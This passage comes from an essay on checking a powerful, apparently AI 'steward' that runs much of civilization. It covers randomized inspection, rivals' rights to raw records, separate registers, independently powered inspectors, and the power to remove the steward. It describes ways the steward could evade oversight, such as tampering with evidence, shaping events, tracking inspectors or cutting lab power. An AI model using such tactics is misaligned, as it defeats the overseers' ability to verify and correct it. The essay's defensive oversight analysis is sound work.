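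Random inspection can work without keeping earlier visits secret. In another version of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the untrusted party publishes all its answers before the judge chooses which ones to check, and the number of checks is about the same. The steward can't adapt answers it has already published, but it might still tamper with evidence in the chosen villages, so inspectors need to arrive quickly and without warning. They should also choose places in proportion to population, because otherwise the small share of false answers that could escape notice might include the largest cities.

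Besides finished statistics, the rival should have the right to see raw records, a list of every file that exists and the number of tests behind each finding, and to collect its own samples. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators need legal mandates to gain bargaining power. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to meet a legal requirement. A right to specific records and samples would leave less room for minimal compliance than a general duty to undergo evaluation.

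The judge can also discourage withholding. If the steward blocks access to a region, the judge could assume the lowest baseline for that region consistent with the rest of the evidence. A steward with good records would then want to show them. But the rule would also penalize the steward when a power failure or a flooded archive makes records unavailable, so it should probably get a chance to prove that it wasn't responsible.

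None of these measures would stop the steward from shaping the events themselves, even if every record were accurate. PJM dealt with that problem at Camden Yards by refusing to use a baseline the customer could raise. The equivalent here would be to rely where possible on data from before the steward took office, and to require logs of its vaccine shipments and other actions in the comparison regions. Several institutions would need to receive these logs as the actions happened.

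### Who would run the independent systems

Sensors need electricity, communications and spare parts, and inspectors need transport. A steward that runs much of civilization might supply all of these. It could then work out where the inspectors were going, or cut power to a laboratory when that suited it. An irrevocable legal right gives little protection if the steward also runs the courts and police that enforce it.

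The independent system could be small enough to avoid much of this dependence. A few dozen people with their own vehicles and paper notebooks could visit 148 villages. Sewage laboratories would need more equipment, but they could have their own generators and spare parts. Such a system would be much easier to protect than a second health service, although people would have to keep the necessary skills and do some of the laboratory work themselves.

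Money could come from a fund set aside before the steward takes office. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar fund for AI evaluators, in which companies and governments would pool money so that no company pays its own evaluator. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool that depends on yearly contributions would be less secure, because the steward might control the budgets that fund it.

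The people who keep the independent records could also be biased or corrupt. Overseers could give separate registers to two bodies, one that wants to keep the steward and another that wants to replace it. When the registers disagree about a village, the judge can send an inspector there. Separate registers restore the disagreement that refereed learning depends on, because the rival no longer gets its answers from the steward. The arrangement would fail if both bodies bought their equipment or software from the same compromised supplier.

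Even a successful independent system may not change the official account. Inflación Verdadera, the website that published the independent Argentine index, began in 2007, but the government's manipulation continued until 2015. Overseers would also need someone with the power to correct the steward's figures or remove the steward from office without its cooperation.
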